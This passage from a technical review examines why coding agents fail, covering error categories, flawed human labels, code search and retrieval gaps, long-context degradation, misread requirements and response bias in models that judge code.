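| Total | 3,896 | 112 | 1,888 | 5,896 |

The last column is a poor guide to how language-model agents fail, because nearly a third of the false alarms come from tools with no language model and only 112 come from general agents. Limited context accounts for a much larger share of those 112 than of the total, though 103 of the 112 come from Claude Code and only 9 from Codex.

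One detector, IRIS running GPT-4, accounts for 1,640 of the 3,734 cases in family B. IRIS uses a language model to decide which functions could be dangerous, then passes the list to a conventional analyser. In Java projects it wrongly listed `Map.put()`, a very common method for storing items in a lookup table, which caused many false alarms. Counting warnings therefore gives great weight to one bad decision about a widely used function, much as pooling five runs gives extra weight to a setting that PerfSense always gets wrong.

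Percentages can also mislead when a tool improves. When GPT-5.4 replaced GPT-4 in IRIS, the share of false alarms caused by overlooked safeguards rose from 4% to 21%, even though their number fell from 80 to 45. The share rose only because misidentified program points fell much further, from 1,640 to 116.

### One cause for each false alarm

A false alarm can have several causes, but Li and colleagues record only one. They check the families in the order B, A, D, C and stop at the first that applies. They ask whether the tool started from a relevant place in the code, then whether it followed a complete and possible path from there, then whether it understood the code along that path, and finally whether its conclusion fits the instructions. They use this order because later steps depend on earlier ones. For example, reading every line correctly can't justify a warning about a path that the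 program never takes.

The order in which causes are checked greatly affects the counts. Suppose that, out of 100 false alarms, 60 have a misidentified program point, 50 have limited context, and 30 of these have both. Checking program points first assigns 60 cases to program points and 20 to context. Checking context first assigns 50 to context and 30 to program points, which makes context the main cause.

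The 21% for family A leaves out every false alarm that also had a misidentified program point, so it probably underestimates how often tools read too little code. The figure for family C, prompt misalignment, is even less informative. Because this family comes last in the sorting, its four cases are only those where the tool got everything else right and still departed from its instructions. They don't show that models nearly always follow instructions.

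Codex also made most of its labelling mistakes when choosing one cause from several contributing factors, where it didn't apply the order consistently. Wang and colleagues don't describe a rule for such cases, so a PerfSense error that fits two categories could have gone into either.

### Labels made from too little context

Many studies of software use labels that people assigned by reading, often with only part of the relevant material. In *Agentic Repository Mining*, Härtel (2026) compared three language models (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Mistral Large 3 and Llama 3.3 70B) with four existing sets of such labels. Depending on the version of the experiment, the model either received prepared context or explored the repository itself as an agent.

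In 254 of 648 cases, at least two of the main versions disagreed with the human label. Härtel examined 100 of these by hand and reached the diagnoses in the table, where a "commit" is a recorded change to a repository.

| Task | Ambiguous specification | Label should change | Label holds | Can't be resolved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does a changed line help fix a bug? | 18 | 7 | 6 | 3 | 34 |
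| Does a review comment discuss a security defect? | 6 | 20 | 1 | 1 | 28 |
| Is a repository a real software project? | 9 | 4 | 9 | 1 | 23 |
| What is the purpose of a commit? | 7 | 6 | 1 | 1 | 15 |
| Total | 40 | 37 | 17 | 6 | 100 |

The original label held in only 17 cases. Härtel examined a larger fraction of the disagreements for some tasks than for others, but correcting for this makes little difference. The original label would then hold in about 18% of all 254 disagreements.

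Ambiguous specifications were the most common problem. In the task about changed lines, for instance, the possible answers include "bug fix" and "test". When a programmer adds a test to confirm that a bug is gone, either answer is reasonable, and the instructions don't specify which takes priority. A model that picks "test" loses a point if the human annotators picked "bug fix", even though it read the code correctly.

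Other labels were wrong because the annotators had seen too little. One commit, whose message mentioned a fix to `list.size == 0`, was labelled "corrective", meaning that it repaired a fault. But the programmer had only replaced `list.size()==0` with the equivalent `list.isEmpty()` and altered some logging, so the label should have been "perfective", meaning a tidy-up. An agent could find this out by opening the change, but a model given only the message could not.

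The security task shows how much such labels can lower a score. Härtel had labeled the comments for an earlier study without the discussion around them, and 44 of the 135 comments in the new sample were labeled "unclear". The agents could read the discussion and almost never answered "unclear". An agent that always gives a definite answer can get at most 91 of the 135 right, or 67%. The best agent on this task scored 63.7%, so it agreed with about 94% of the definite labels.

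Some of those 44 comments may really be unclear, in which case the agents were overconfident. Härtel also made the diagnoses alone, partly reviewing labels from his own earlier work, and covered only cases where models' answers had differed from the label. A label that "should change" shouldn't necessarily change to the answer the models gave. The results are good evidence that the labels are unreliable, but they don't establish the models' true accuracy.

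PerfSense's task has no "unclear" option. A setting like `column_index_cache_size_in_kb`, whose effect probably depends on partition size, must be labeled either sensitive or insensitive.

### What a usable error category needs

An error category is most useful if it names something researchers can change to make the answer right. They can then test the category instead of relying on their reading of the agent's messages. If they suspect that the name "gc" misled PerfSense, they can give the setting a neutral name and run PerfSense again. If they suspect a misunderstood requirement, they can state the 5% threshold and the workload in the prompt. For the supposed leak in `create_cache`, they can add the code of `zs_create_pool`. Li and colleagues did something similar for missed vulnerabilities. They gave four tools the names of relevant functions, and all four found more vulnerabilities.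 Because a model's answers vary, researchers need to run each version of the prompt several times and the original prompt equally often for comparison.

Sorting the errors doesn't help if the label is wrong, so someone has to check the label first, preferably without seeing the agent's answer. Cases with two defensible answers need a separate category and shouldn't count as agent errors. Reviewers should also check a sample of the answers that matched their labels, because correcting labels only where the agent disagreed can only raise its score.

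The counts should also show how many different mistakes there are. For PerfSense, each setting should be listed once, with the number of runs in which the agents misjudged it. For IRIS, `Map.put()` should be listed once, with the number of false alarms it produced. At least two people should sort the same cases separately and report how often they agree. If either of two changes would correct an error, the error belongs in both categories, even though the percentages will then add up to more than 100.

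## Code the agent never reads: search and retrieval

If an agent gets an answer wrong because it never read the relevant code, a clearer question may not help. The code has to be in the context window, and in a large repository that depends on search. The usual methods are keyword search, similarity search, following a call graph, and exploration in which the model decides what to open next.

### What each search method misses

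The short program below is invented. Someone asks an agent whether the setting `safe_mode` affects performance.

```java
// Orders.java
void save(Order order) {
    table.add(order);
    finish(table, conf.safe_mode);
}

// Util.java
void finish(Table t, boolean flag) {
    if (flag) t.channel.force(true);
}
```

It very probably does. With `safe_mode` on, every saved order triggers Java's `force`, which makes the program wait until the data is on the disk. But the call to `force` happens inside `finish`, and nothing in that function refers to safety, saving or speed.

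Keyword search matches exact text, so a search for `safe_mode` returns the line in `save` but not the body of `finish`, where the same value is named `flag`. Searching for `finish` would then find that function, along with every other use of a common word. Sourcegraph's *Why coding agents fail in large codebases* gives a similar example from Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines. Searching one directory for "allocate" returns 47 lines, while the function in question is defined once and called in 12 places.

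Similarity search compares meanings. A model converts each chunk of code into an embedding, a list of numbers designed so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The search tool converts the question in the same way and returns the chunks that score highest on a measure such as cosine similarity,

similarity = (q · c) / (|q| |c|),

where q and c are the embeddings of the question and the chunk. This can match "remove" in a question with "delete" in the code. It has little to work with in `finish`, though, and a question about `safe_mode` could easily score higher against a page of documentation about safety.

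A call graph connects `save` to `finish` in one step, whatever the functions' names. PerfSense uses this method. A call graph can fail when a program chooses which function to run only while it is running, as programs with plug-ins do, and it omits links that aren't calls, such as two functions using the same file. In a large program, following the graph also returns far too much, because `save` may lead to hundreds of functions.

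Language models seem to be poor at working out a call graph by reading the code. *RepoReasoner* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) gave seven models source files from Python projects and asked which files a particular test would run. Even when all the files supplied were relevant, DeepSeek-R1 listed only 36% of the files the test used, though 95% of those it listed were correct. Gemini 2.5 Flash listed the largest share, 56%. The 20,000-token input limit may have kept some files out, which would explain part of the shortfall.

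An agent that explores the code itself can combine all these methods, and it can also open `finish` because `save` calls it. But it may skip `finish` if the model guesses from the name that the function only does routine cleanup.

### ContextBench: how much of the necessary code agents find

*ContextBench* (2026) tests this on 1,136 reported problems from 66 repositories in eight programming languages. Experienced developers started from the known fix for each problem, traced the other code needed to write it, and marked that code by file, block (such as a function or class) and line. The average problem needs about 4 files, 20 blocks and 460 lines.

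To check whether the marked code was sufficient, the researchers gave GPT-5 only that code and let it try five times to write a fix that passed the project's tests. If every attempt failed, two more annotators marked the code in turn, and all three then agreed on a final version.

Before submitting a fix, each agent had to list the code it had used to write it. Recall here is the share of the marked code that the agent listed, and precision is the share of the listed code that was marked. The table gives the results for five agents, all running GPT-5, on a subset of 500 tasks.

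| Agent | File recall | File precision | Block recall | Block precision | Line recall | Line precision | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mini-SWE-agent | 68.2% | 70.9% | 64.5% | 36.9% | 60.6% | 30.1% | 47.2% |
| Agentless | 60.9% | 35.2% | 32.8% | 34.4% | 46.1% | 31.8% | 45.2% |
| SWE-agent | 72.6% | 53.7% | 62.5% | 31.2% | 47.6% | 22.8% | 49.0% |
| OpenHands | 73.3% | 40.0% | 50.5% | 28.3% | 47.2% | 20.3% | 49.0% |
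| Prometheus | 71.7% | 33.6% | 64.6% | 25.8% | 58.4% | 19.5% | 51.2% |

The simplest of these is mini-SWE-agent, which searches with basic shell commands. SWE-agent and OpenHands add tools for navigating files, Agentless narrows its search in fixed stages and uses embeddings, and Prometheus searches a graph of the repository. The more complex methods did little to improve retrieval, as none of the other agents had higher line recall than mini-SWE-agent and only Agentless had higher line precision.

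Prometheus solved the most problems despite having the lowest precision at every level. Apart from a tie between SWE-agent and OpenHands, ranking the agents by line precision exactly reverses their ranking by problems solved. This is weak evidence that irrelevant code helps. Prometheus solved only 20 more of the 500 problems than mini-SWE-agent, a gap that could be partly chance. The annotators also marked as little code as possible, so some of the "irrelevant" lines on an agent's list may have been useful. The results do suggest that extra code harmed GPT-5 less than missing files did. Agentless found the fewest of the necessary files and solved the fewest problems.

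The researchers also ran mini-SWE-agent with four different models:

| Model | File recall | Line recall | Line precision | Necessary code opened but not listed | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 72.0% | 58.8% | 37.4% | 19.6% | 53.0% |
| GPT-5 | 68.2% | 60.6% | 30.1% | 17.9% | 47.2% |
| Devstral 2 | 66.0% | 40.4% | 48.5% | 43.5% | 40.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 58.7% | 31.3% | 52.9% | 43.1% | 36.4% |

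They conclude that models favour recall over precision, reading widely so as not to miss anything. That fits GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, but Devstral 2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had higher precision than recall. The two models that favoured recall solved more problems, and all four rank in the same order by problems solved as by file recall. This doesn't prove that they solved more problems because they found more files, since better models may be better at both searching and fixing.

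The column for code opened but not listed shows that Gemini 2.5 Pro and Devstral 2 left out more than 40% of the necessary code they had opened. *ContextBench* treats this as a gap between the code an agent inspects and the code it uses, which is probably real to some extent. But the agents write the lists themselves, and a model could use a function it had read earlier without listing it.

### Three searches that went wrong

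The study traces several failures to the search. In one, the task was to change how Requests, a Python library for web traffic, handles empty headers. Prometheus retrieved two methods of the class that stores the headers but not its constructor, the method that creates a new object. The agent's fix passed the constructor data in a form it couldn't accept, and 26 tests failed.

Agentless had to fix an error in Django, a framework for building websites. The bug report described the symptom, which was two database tables with the same name. The first stage of the search picked ten files that mostly concerned database models and settings, but missed `model_checks.py`, the file that produces the error message. Later stages only narrow down the files chosen in the first, so they could not find the right place.

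OpenHands worked on a Django bug that affected time zones in several kinds of database. It searched for an SQL function that only MySQL uses, so the search returned only the MySQL code. The agent fixed that code and left the SQLite and Oracle versions alone, even though a directory listing had shown both folders and the agent had reproduced the bug in SQLite.

Of these three failures, the OpenHands one is perhaps the hardest to blame on the search tool, because the agent had enough information to know that other databases besides MySQL were affected, and one more search would have found them. Newer models may depend less on particular tools. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) ran Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code on 45 hard tasks, once without the shell and twice without the file-editing tools. The model passed between 34 and 37 tasks in every run, about the same as with all the tools.

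### Fixed pipelines against general agents

ContextBench varies the agent or the model but always gives the agent a description of the problem. Finding security flaws is harder in one respect, because the agent isn't told where to start. Li and colleagues tested this with their 265 known vulnerabilities, 110 in C or C++ and 155 in Java. They ran their five specialised detectors, which are fixed pipelines, on the same model as Codex, GPT-5.4, to compare the search procedures without a difference in models. Not every pipeline looks for every type of flaw, so the table compares each one with Codex only on the vulnerabilities it is meant to find.

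| Fixed pipeline | Vulnerabilities covered | Found by the pipeline | Found by Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| RepoAudit | 110 (C/C++) | 2 (2%) | 66 (60%) |
| KNighter | 110 (C/C++) | 0 | 66 (60%) |
| IRIS | 105 (Java) | 33 (31%) | 60 (57%) |
| LLMDFA | 39 (Java) | 1 (3%) | 16 (41%) |
| INFERROI | 50 (Java) | 33 (66%) | 39 (78%) |

Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, found 65 of the C/C++ vulnerabilities, slightly fewer than Codex, and 127 of the Java ones, considerably more than Codex.

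RepoAudit has the model trace the program's possible paths from a built-in list of functions that allocate or release memory. The default list covers only common functions, while large projects tend to have their own, so RepoAudit produced no warnings for the 50 memory leaks in the test. LLMDFA instead shows the model a few examples and has it guess which functions matter, but the guesses tend to resemble the examples rather than the project's own code. IRIS examines every function that the project defines or imports, which may be why it did much better.

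IRIS found 43 of its 105 vulnerabilities with GPT-4 but only 33 with GPT-5.4, a stronger model, although GPT-5.4 raised fewer false alarms. Being better at analysing code doesn't help if the pipeline never shows the model the right function.

The vulnerabilities came from published collections, so GPT-5.4 may have seen some of them during training. Li and colleagues turned off internet search, but the model could still draw on that training data. The pipelines used the same model and could have benefited too, but an agent that can open any file probably has more opportunity to use the data than a model answering narrow questions about a path. The advantage of general agents on unfamiliar code could therefore be smaller than it appears in the table.

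### The function that neither agent noticed

Codex and Claude Code still missed about 40% of the C/C++ vulnerabilities. Li and colleagues attribute 40 of Codex's 44 misses and 40 of Claude Code's 45 to two causes. Either the agent didn't recognise what an important function does, or it recognised the function but didn't check all the places that call it.

In one of the missed leaks, the program calls `nlmsg_new`, which allocates memory for a message. If a later step fails, the program returns early without releasing that memory. Both agents searched the file for functions that might allocate memory, but neither identified `nlmsg_new`.

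Li and colleagues think the likely reason is the size and complexity of the file, which has more than 17,000 lines. The name `nlmsg_new` may also have contributed, because programmers often put "alloc" in the names of functions that allocate memory, and a search for "alloc" would miss it. As with `finish`, an agent would have to read the function, or already know what it does, to see why it matters.

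File size seems to matter more generally. In both C/C++ and Java, the vulnerabilities the general agents missed tended to be in larger files than the ones they found. IRIS and INFERROI showed little sign of this, presumably because they use conventional program analysis to turn the code into something more compact before the model judges it. But the comparison doesn't separate length from difficulty. A 17,000-line file is likely to contain more complicated code than a 500-line one, and an agent might struggle with that code even in a short file.

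### Supplying the list of functions

To find out how much the unrecognised functions mattered, Li and colleagues gave four tools a complete list of the functions that allocate and release memory in each project. They left everything else the same and repeated the test on the 50 memory leaks.

| Tool | Found without the list | Found with the list |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (Claude Sonnet 4.6) | 40 (80%) | 48 (96%) |
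| Codex (GPT-5.4) | 34 (68%) | 45 (90%) |
| CodeQL (no language model) | 3 (6%) | 28 (56%) |
| RepoAudit (GPT-5.4) | 0 | 24 (48%) |

Codex had missed 16 leaks and found 11 more overall, while Claude Code had missed 10 and found 8 more. The model could evidently recognise most of these leaks once it knew which functions to follow. Some of the gain could be luck, since an agent's results vary from run to run, but the improvements of 48 and 50 percentage points in the other two tools are far too large to be explained by luck.

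With the same model and the same list, the fixed pipeline, RepoAudit, still found fewer leaks than the general agent, Codex (24 versus 45). RepoAudit prompts the model to describe each path through the code in a set format, which another part of the program then parses. Many descriptions were incomplete or in a form the program couldn't parse, so RepoAudit missed leaks even when it had started in the right place.

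In practice, someone has to write the list. A project's developers could probably do this fairly quickly because they know their own functions, but an outside reviewer might have to read much of the code first. An agent could draft the list before it starts looking for flaws, much as IRIS does. Its list would contain some mistakes that the complete list avoided, so the figures above are closer to an upper limit. The comparison also covers only recall, and more starting points could produce more false alarms.

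### Search index or plain files: nine Kubernetes bugs

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) for code usually relies on an index built in advance. The agent queries the index and gets back the best-matching pieces of code. Alternatively, the agent can search the files itself as it works. In April 2026 an engineer writing for the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF) compared the two approaches on nine bugs in Kubernetes.

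Each agent ran Claude Opus 4.6 and saw only the description of the bug. One had only an index that combined keyword and similarity search, and another had only a copy of the files. A hybrid had both but had to query the index first, because in early trials it had skipped the index whenever the description named a file. The engineer compared each fix with the one that Kubernetes contributors had proposed.

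| Agent | Average time | Calls to the model | Tokens processed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Index only | 1 min 16 s | 4 | 187,000 |
| Files only | 2 min 24 s | 6 | 189,000 |
| Index and files | 2 min 25 s | 8 | 264,000 |

The index saved time but not tokens. Each call resends the whole conversation to the model, so the hybrid agent, which made the most calls, used the most tokens even though it took in less new text than the index-only agent.

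The agents also often stopped too soon, failing to see what else had to change. One bug required changes to two sorting functions, and the index-only agent fixed just one. For another bug, all three agents corrected the main fault but missed related changes needed in `proxier.go`. For a third, the hybrid and files-only agents found a partial fix already in the code and missed the second change still needed. When the description named the file, the function and the expected behaviour, all three agents did well and the search method hardly mattered.

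The engineer concludes that retrieval helps an agent navigate but doesn't help it reason about the whole system. Nine bugs with one five-minute session per agent can't establish that, and the post gives no total scores for the quality of the fixes. But the conclusion is consistent with the OpenHands failure on Django's time zones, where the agent had seen the other databases and didn't follow up on them.

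Sourcegraph ran agents 1,281 times on large open-source projects and reached nearly the opposite conclusion, that most such failures come from poor search tools. In one task, an agent with only local files changed 2 of the 7 files that needed changing, while an agent with Sourcegraph's search tools found all 7. The tools raised the average score by 0.259, on what appears to be a scale from 0 to 1, in repositories of 400,000 to 2 million lines, but lowered it by 0.080 in smaller ones. Because Sourcegraph sells the tools it tested, the size of the benefit needs independent confirmation, though the company had little reason to invent the lower scores in smaller repositories.

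Both could be right about different bugs. If the code that still needs changing refers directly to the altered function, a tool that lists every reference will find it, provided the agent uses the tool. The tool will miss code that is related only because SQLite and MySQL need the same behaviour.

### When the needed code is there, among much else

An agent could avoid missing anything by reading far more than it needs, but only if the extra text doesn't make the model worse at using the important part. Researchers disagree about how much worse the extra text makes it.

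Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, put everything a model needed at the start of the input, the question at the end and irrelevant text in between. They also checked whether the model could copy out the needed text word for word. With 30,000 tokens of input, Llama-3.1-8B could copy it for 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems, as many as with short inputs, but its accuracy in answering them was 24.2% lower. Accuracy fell even when the filler was only blank spaces, and they conclude that length alone hurts performance.

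Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, reports that what fills the input matters much more than its length, at least when the task is to look something up. Small models had to find a four-digit code for a named thing, such as a river. When the rest of the input was random words, random numbers or one repeated sentence, Qwen2.5-1.5B was right at least 96% of the time, even at 32,000 tokens. When the rest was similar statements about codes, some of which gave a different code for the same thing, accuracy was between 11% and 21% for inputs of 8,000 tokens or more. Du and colleagues' problems mostly require some reasoning as well as lookup, so the two findings don't necessarily conflict.

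Large repositories contain plenty of text that could compete in this way, including old versions of functions, stand-ins used for testing and files with the same name in many folders. Code that shares no words with the question is also difficult to find. *Instruction Capacity* (2026) describes an earlier test, NoLiMa, in which models had to connect a question with a passage by meaning alone, much as an agent must connect `safe_mode` with `finish`. At 32,000 tokens, 11 of the 13 models scored less than half their scores on short inputs.

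Studies of code show losses too, though they don't isolate length as cleanly. In *LongCodeBench* (Rando, Kyuragi and colleagues, 2025), an early test of code tasks with very long inputs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score dropped from 29% to 3% as inputs grew. In *RepoReasoner*, models had to predict the result of a line of test code. DeepSeek-R1 got 69.1% right when it received exactly the files that the test uses. With files chosen by keyword search, it got 58.5% right at 10,000 tokens and 58.3% at 30,000. Tripling the retrieved code presumably brought in some of the missing files, but any benefit was cancelled out.

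Most of these models are small or old, and stronger ones do much better. Arjmandi (2026), in *Distractor-Aware Truncation*, tested four models on questions about simple facts scattered through inputs of up to 32,000 tokens, most of them padded with text from books. Cutting the input to a quarter of its length without removing any of the facts raised Claude Haiku 4.5's score from 20% to 28% and Claude Sonnet 4.6's from about 33% to 43%. It made no significant difference to Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5. When Arjmandi cut the same amount from the middle without checking what was there, GPT-5.5's score fell from 92% to 31%.

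For a strong model, leaving out necessary context is much worse than including too much, at least at these lengths. The ContextBench results also suggest this.

Models still do worse on very long inputs. Agentpedia reproduces results from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for GraphWalks, a test in which the model follows links through a long list of connections, much like following calls through a program. Claude Mythos 5 scored 91.1 on inputs of up to 256,000 tokens and 79.4 on inputs of up to 1 million. Claude Opus 4.8 fell from 85.9 to 68.1 over the same increase. Longer lists also contain more connections, so length is probably not the only cause.

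### What a larger window solves

With a context window of 1 million tokens, an agent can load all the code in a small project, including `finish` and every function like it, without needing to search. In a larger project, it can at least read whole files and keep them in context, which should prevent mistakes like the missing constructor in Requests.

An agent may not read code even when it fits in the context window. At 10 tokens a line, the file containing the call to `nlmsg_new` is about 170,000 tokens. *PHREEQC-MCQ-200* (2026) lists the window of GPT-5.4, the model behind Codex, as 1 million tokens. The whole file would have fitted, but Codex searched it for likely names instead. That is a reasonable way to save money, since each later call to the model would otherwise send those 170,000 tokens again.

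The same study, which is about a scientific simulator rather than code, also tested putting more material directly into the prompt. Raising the limit fivefold increased GPT-5.4's average input from about 155,000 tokens per question to 410,000. The model then answered 22 of 37 questions correctly, compared with 24 before. A difference of two questions means little, but the extra text clearly didn't improve accuracy much.

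An agent working on a project the size of Keycloak still has to choose what to read and what to remember. Anthropic says that Claude Fable 5 stays focused over millions of tokens in long tasks and improves its work by using its own notes. Notes could well help an agent keep track of code it read hours earlier, but they can't help with code it never opened, such as a function like `finish` that it assumed from the name was housekeeping.

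## Misread requirements: answering a different question from the one asked

An agent can have all the code it needs in its context window and still answer the wrong question. Wang and colleagues attribute 26.8% of PerfSense's errors to misunderstood requirements, a category that covers at least three problems with different remedies. The requirement may be vague enough to allow several readings. It may be clear, but the model replaces it with a broader or more familiar one. Or the model may start with the right requirement and lose track of it during a long task.

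### Vague, replaced or dropped

In *Instruct or Interact?* (2024), Zhang, Yu and colleagues had GPT-3.5 adapt pieces of Python code to fit into new programs, then traced 202 defects to their causes. Only 13 came from unclear requirements, such as a request for the area of a sector that didn't say whether the angle was in degrees or radians. In 144 cases, the requirement was clear, but the code did something else. For example, a music player was supposed to return `False` if there was no previous song, but GPT-3.5 made it jump to the end of the playlist, as many real players do.

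Models trained to reason at length make similar substitutions. *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (2025) describes a puzzle with the condition "permanently infertile". A model changed this to "temporarily infertile", which turned the puzzle into a well-known one about Fibonacci numbers.

Dropped requirements are mainly a problem in long sessions. When a conversation approaches the limit of the context window, most coding agents have the model summarise it and continue from the summary, a step called compaction. According to *Context Compaction Theory* (2026), Codex warns users that repeated compaction can make the model less accurate. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) examines 269 constraints that users set in 44 real coding sessions. About 81% survived compaction, but the summaries dropped instructions about how to work, or what not to do, about six times as often as descriptions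 of what to build. An agent can work out what it was building from the code it has already written, but that code may not reflect an instruction such as "count only changes above 5%".

PerfSense is unlikely to drop its question, because the question is in the last prompt. Its misunderstandings are more likely to come from a vague or replaced requirement.

### Telling them apart

All three problems can produce the same wrong answer, so the answer alone doesn't identify the cause. Someone investigating an error can change one thing at a time and run the agent again:

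| Change | If the requirement was vague | If the model replaced it | If the model dropped it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for the criterion at the start and again before the answer | Different versions in different runs, all compatible with the original | The same wrong version each time | Right at the start, wrong or missing at the end |
| Add the missing threshold or definition at the start | The answer becomes right | Little effect | Little effect |
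| Repeat the original criterion just before the answer | Little effect | Little effect | The answer becomes right |

Real results will be less tidy than these expected patterns. A model may also state the right criterion and then not apply it. Two further changes help detect this. Rewording the question without changing its meaning should not change the answer, but raising the threshold from 5% to 50% should change many "yes" answers to "no".

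It's important to test models with both edits that change only the wording and edits that change the correct verdict, because a model that always answered "yes" would score 100% on the first kind and 0% on the second. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, tested seven models on whether scientific claims went beyond their evidence. The models kept the same verdict after 94.5% of the wording edits, but changed it after only 31.9% of the edits that required a different verdict.

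Comparing several models is an easier way to look for vague requirements. *TestJack* (2026) calls a requirement ambiguous if the prompt doesn't state it and most of the models that otherwise pass the task miss it. By this rule, 29 of the 113 tasks in the coding benchmark DeepSWE have underspecified prompts. Researchers who use the rule could excuse a mistake that most models share, but they at least avoid blaming one model for missing something the prompt didn't ask for.

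### Rewriting PerfSense's question

"Is this setting performance-sensitive?" leaves out most of what a person would need to check the answer. A measurable version for one Cassandra setting might be:

> Start Cassandra with its default settings and read rows at random from 10 MB partitions for ten minutes. Change only `column_index_cache_size_in_kb`, from 2 to 64, and repeat. Does average throughput differ by more than 5%?

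This specifies a workload, a metric, a minimum change and the two values to compare. The table shows how the choice of test could affect the answer for four of the settings discussed earlier. These are predictions based on what the settings do, and only load tests could confirm them.

| Setting | Test where "no" is likely | Test where "yes" is likely |
|---|---|---|
| `column_index_cache_size_in_kb` | Reads from 10 KB partitions | Random reads from 10 MB partitions |
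| `key_cache_size_in_mb` | Writes only | Random reads from more data than fits in memory |
| `_prevalenceDirectory` | Move to another folder on the same disk | Move to a much slower disk |
| `gc_log_threshold_in_ms` | Any ordinary workload | None |

The index limit matters only for large partitions. A 10 MB partition, with about 160 index entries, would probably exceed it, and PerfSense's answer of "sensitive" would then become correct without any change in its analysis. The same is true of `_prevalenceDirectory`. For the garbage-collection log, PerfSense's answer of "sensitive" is wrong in every realistic test, so a vague question can't explain the error.

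The metric matters too, since a larger key cache can take up more memory without affecting throughput.

### Asking for explanations: fewer faulty programs accepted, more correct ones rejected

An obvious remedy for misread requirements is to make models explain their answers. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, tested this on more than 700 short programming tasks from the HumanEval, MBPP and QuixBugs collections. Each task had a written requirement, a correct program and a faulty one. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral Small 3.1 24B had to decide whether each program met its requirement without running it.

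There were three prompts. One asked only for a yes-or-no verdict, another also asked for an explanation, and the "full" prompt asked for a verdict and, if it was "no", an explanation and a corrected program. GPT-4o's results on MBPP, where the published figures imply about 513 programs of each kind, were:

| Prompt | Faulty programs accepted | Correct programs rejected | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
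| Verdict only | 19 (3.7%) | 184 (35.9%) | 80% |
| Verdict and explanation | 0 | about 380 (74.1%) | 63% |
| Full | close to 0 | 451 (87.9%) | 56% |

Rejecting every program would have given an accuracy of 50%. Asking for explanations eliminated all 19 wrong acceptances but added roughly 200 wrong rejections, and also asking for corrections added about 70 more.

The effect of explanations varied among the other models. On MBPP, Gemini's rate of wrong rejections barely changed (34.7% without explanations, 35.1% with them), and Claude's fell slightly, from 58.5% to 55.7%. Mistral's fell from 60.9% to 47.8%, while Llama's rose from 74.7% to 91.9%. The full prompt produced more wrong rejections than the verdict-only prompt in all five models.

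### A change of bias

A verdict depends on how well the model can distinguish faulty programs from correct ones, and on how much suspicion it takes to make the model reject a program. Signal detection theory measures these separately. Let H be the share of faulty programs that the model rejects and F the share of correct programs that it rejects. Then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)],

where z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve. A higher d′ means better discrimination, and a lower c means that the model rejects more readily.

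For GPT-4o on MBPP, asking for an explanation lowers c from about −0.7 to −1.9, a very large shift towards rejection. The effect on d′ is unclear. GPT-4o rejected every faulty program when asked for an explanation, and d′ can't be calculated from a rate of exactly 100%. With the usual small correction, d′ rises from 2.1 to 2.5, but it would have fallen to 1.9 if GPT-4o had accepted three faulty programs. For Claude on MBPP, d′ is about 1.3 with all three prompts.

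Other tasks show a similar pattern. *Represented but misread* (2026) reports 14 comparisons in which researchers tried to make models more or less ready to label a text as AI-written. The criterion c moved reliably in all 14, but d′ did so in only 3. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) applies the same two formulas to models' refusals of unsafe requests and finds that system prompts affect c more than d′.

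The design of Jin and Chen's prompts may explain why the extra instructions didn't help GPT-4o judge better. The model had to give its verdict before its explanation, and because it writes its answer in order, the explanation couldn't improve the verdict. The instructions came before the verdict and could influence it, since a request to explain what is wrong and fix it implies that something is wrong.

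Jin and Chen also sorted the reasons the models gave for 4,190 wrong rejections. In 14.1% the model had added a requirement, and in 11.7% it had misread one. In 48.2% the stated reason was an error in the program's logic, often without an example of an input that would fail. So most of the wrong rejections don't look like misread requirements, although the stated reason may not be the real one. GPT-4o's explanation contradicted its verdict in 61 cases, and in 93% of these the model rejected the program but described it as correct.

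Some of the rejections may have been reasonable. MBPP's requirements are typically a single sentence, and Jin and Chen acknowledge that a "correct" program may reflect only one of several valid readings.

### When missing context looks like misunderstanding

Crupi, Tufano and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization*, found a different balance of errors. They had eight models judge 1,405 Java and 1,281 Python functions, most of them written by other models, and checked the verdicts by running tests. GPT-4-turbo was the best judge, yet it accepted half of the faulty Java functions. On Python, it accepted 35% of the faulty functions and only 46% of the correct ones.

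GPT-4o accepted far fewer faulty programs in Jin and Chen's study, possibly because the faults there were easier to spot. Many were small errors deliberately inserted into a correct program. When Crupi and colleagues inserted errors into functions that GPT-4-turbo and GPT-3.5 had correctly approved, both models rejected at least 88% of the altered versions. But these rejections were partly indiscriminate, since GPT-4-turbo also rejected 21% of the Java functions and 36% of the Python functions after edits that didn't change what the code did, such as renaming a variable.

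The researchers examined 15 wrong acceptances and 15 wrong rejections from each model. The main causes were:

| Wrong verdict | Cause | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty code accepted | Overlooked a fault in the code | 37% |
| Faulty code accepted | Missing information about the surrounding code | 32% |
| Faulty code accepted | Ambiguous requirement | 27% |
| Correct code rejected | Hallucination, such as criticism of a statement that isn't there | 33% |
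| Correct code rejected | Misunderstood a statement in the code | 19% |

Every model counts equally here, including some that could barely do the task, so the shares don't describe GPT-4-turbo in particular.

Missing context is easy to mistake for a misread requirement. Suppose a function has to "close the connection", which in this project means returning it to a shared pool. A model given only the function may approve code that shuts the connection down. It seems to have misread "close", but the definition was in a file it never received. To check, one can add that file without changing the requirement. If the model then gives the right verdict, the problem was retrieval.

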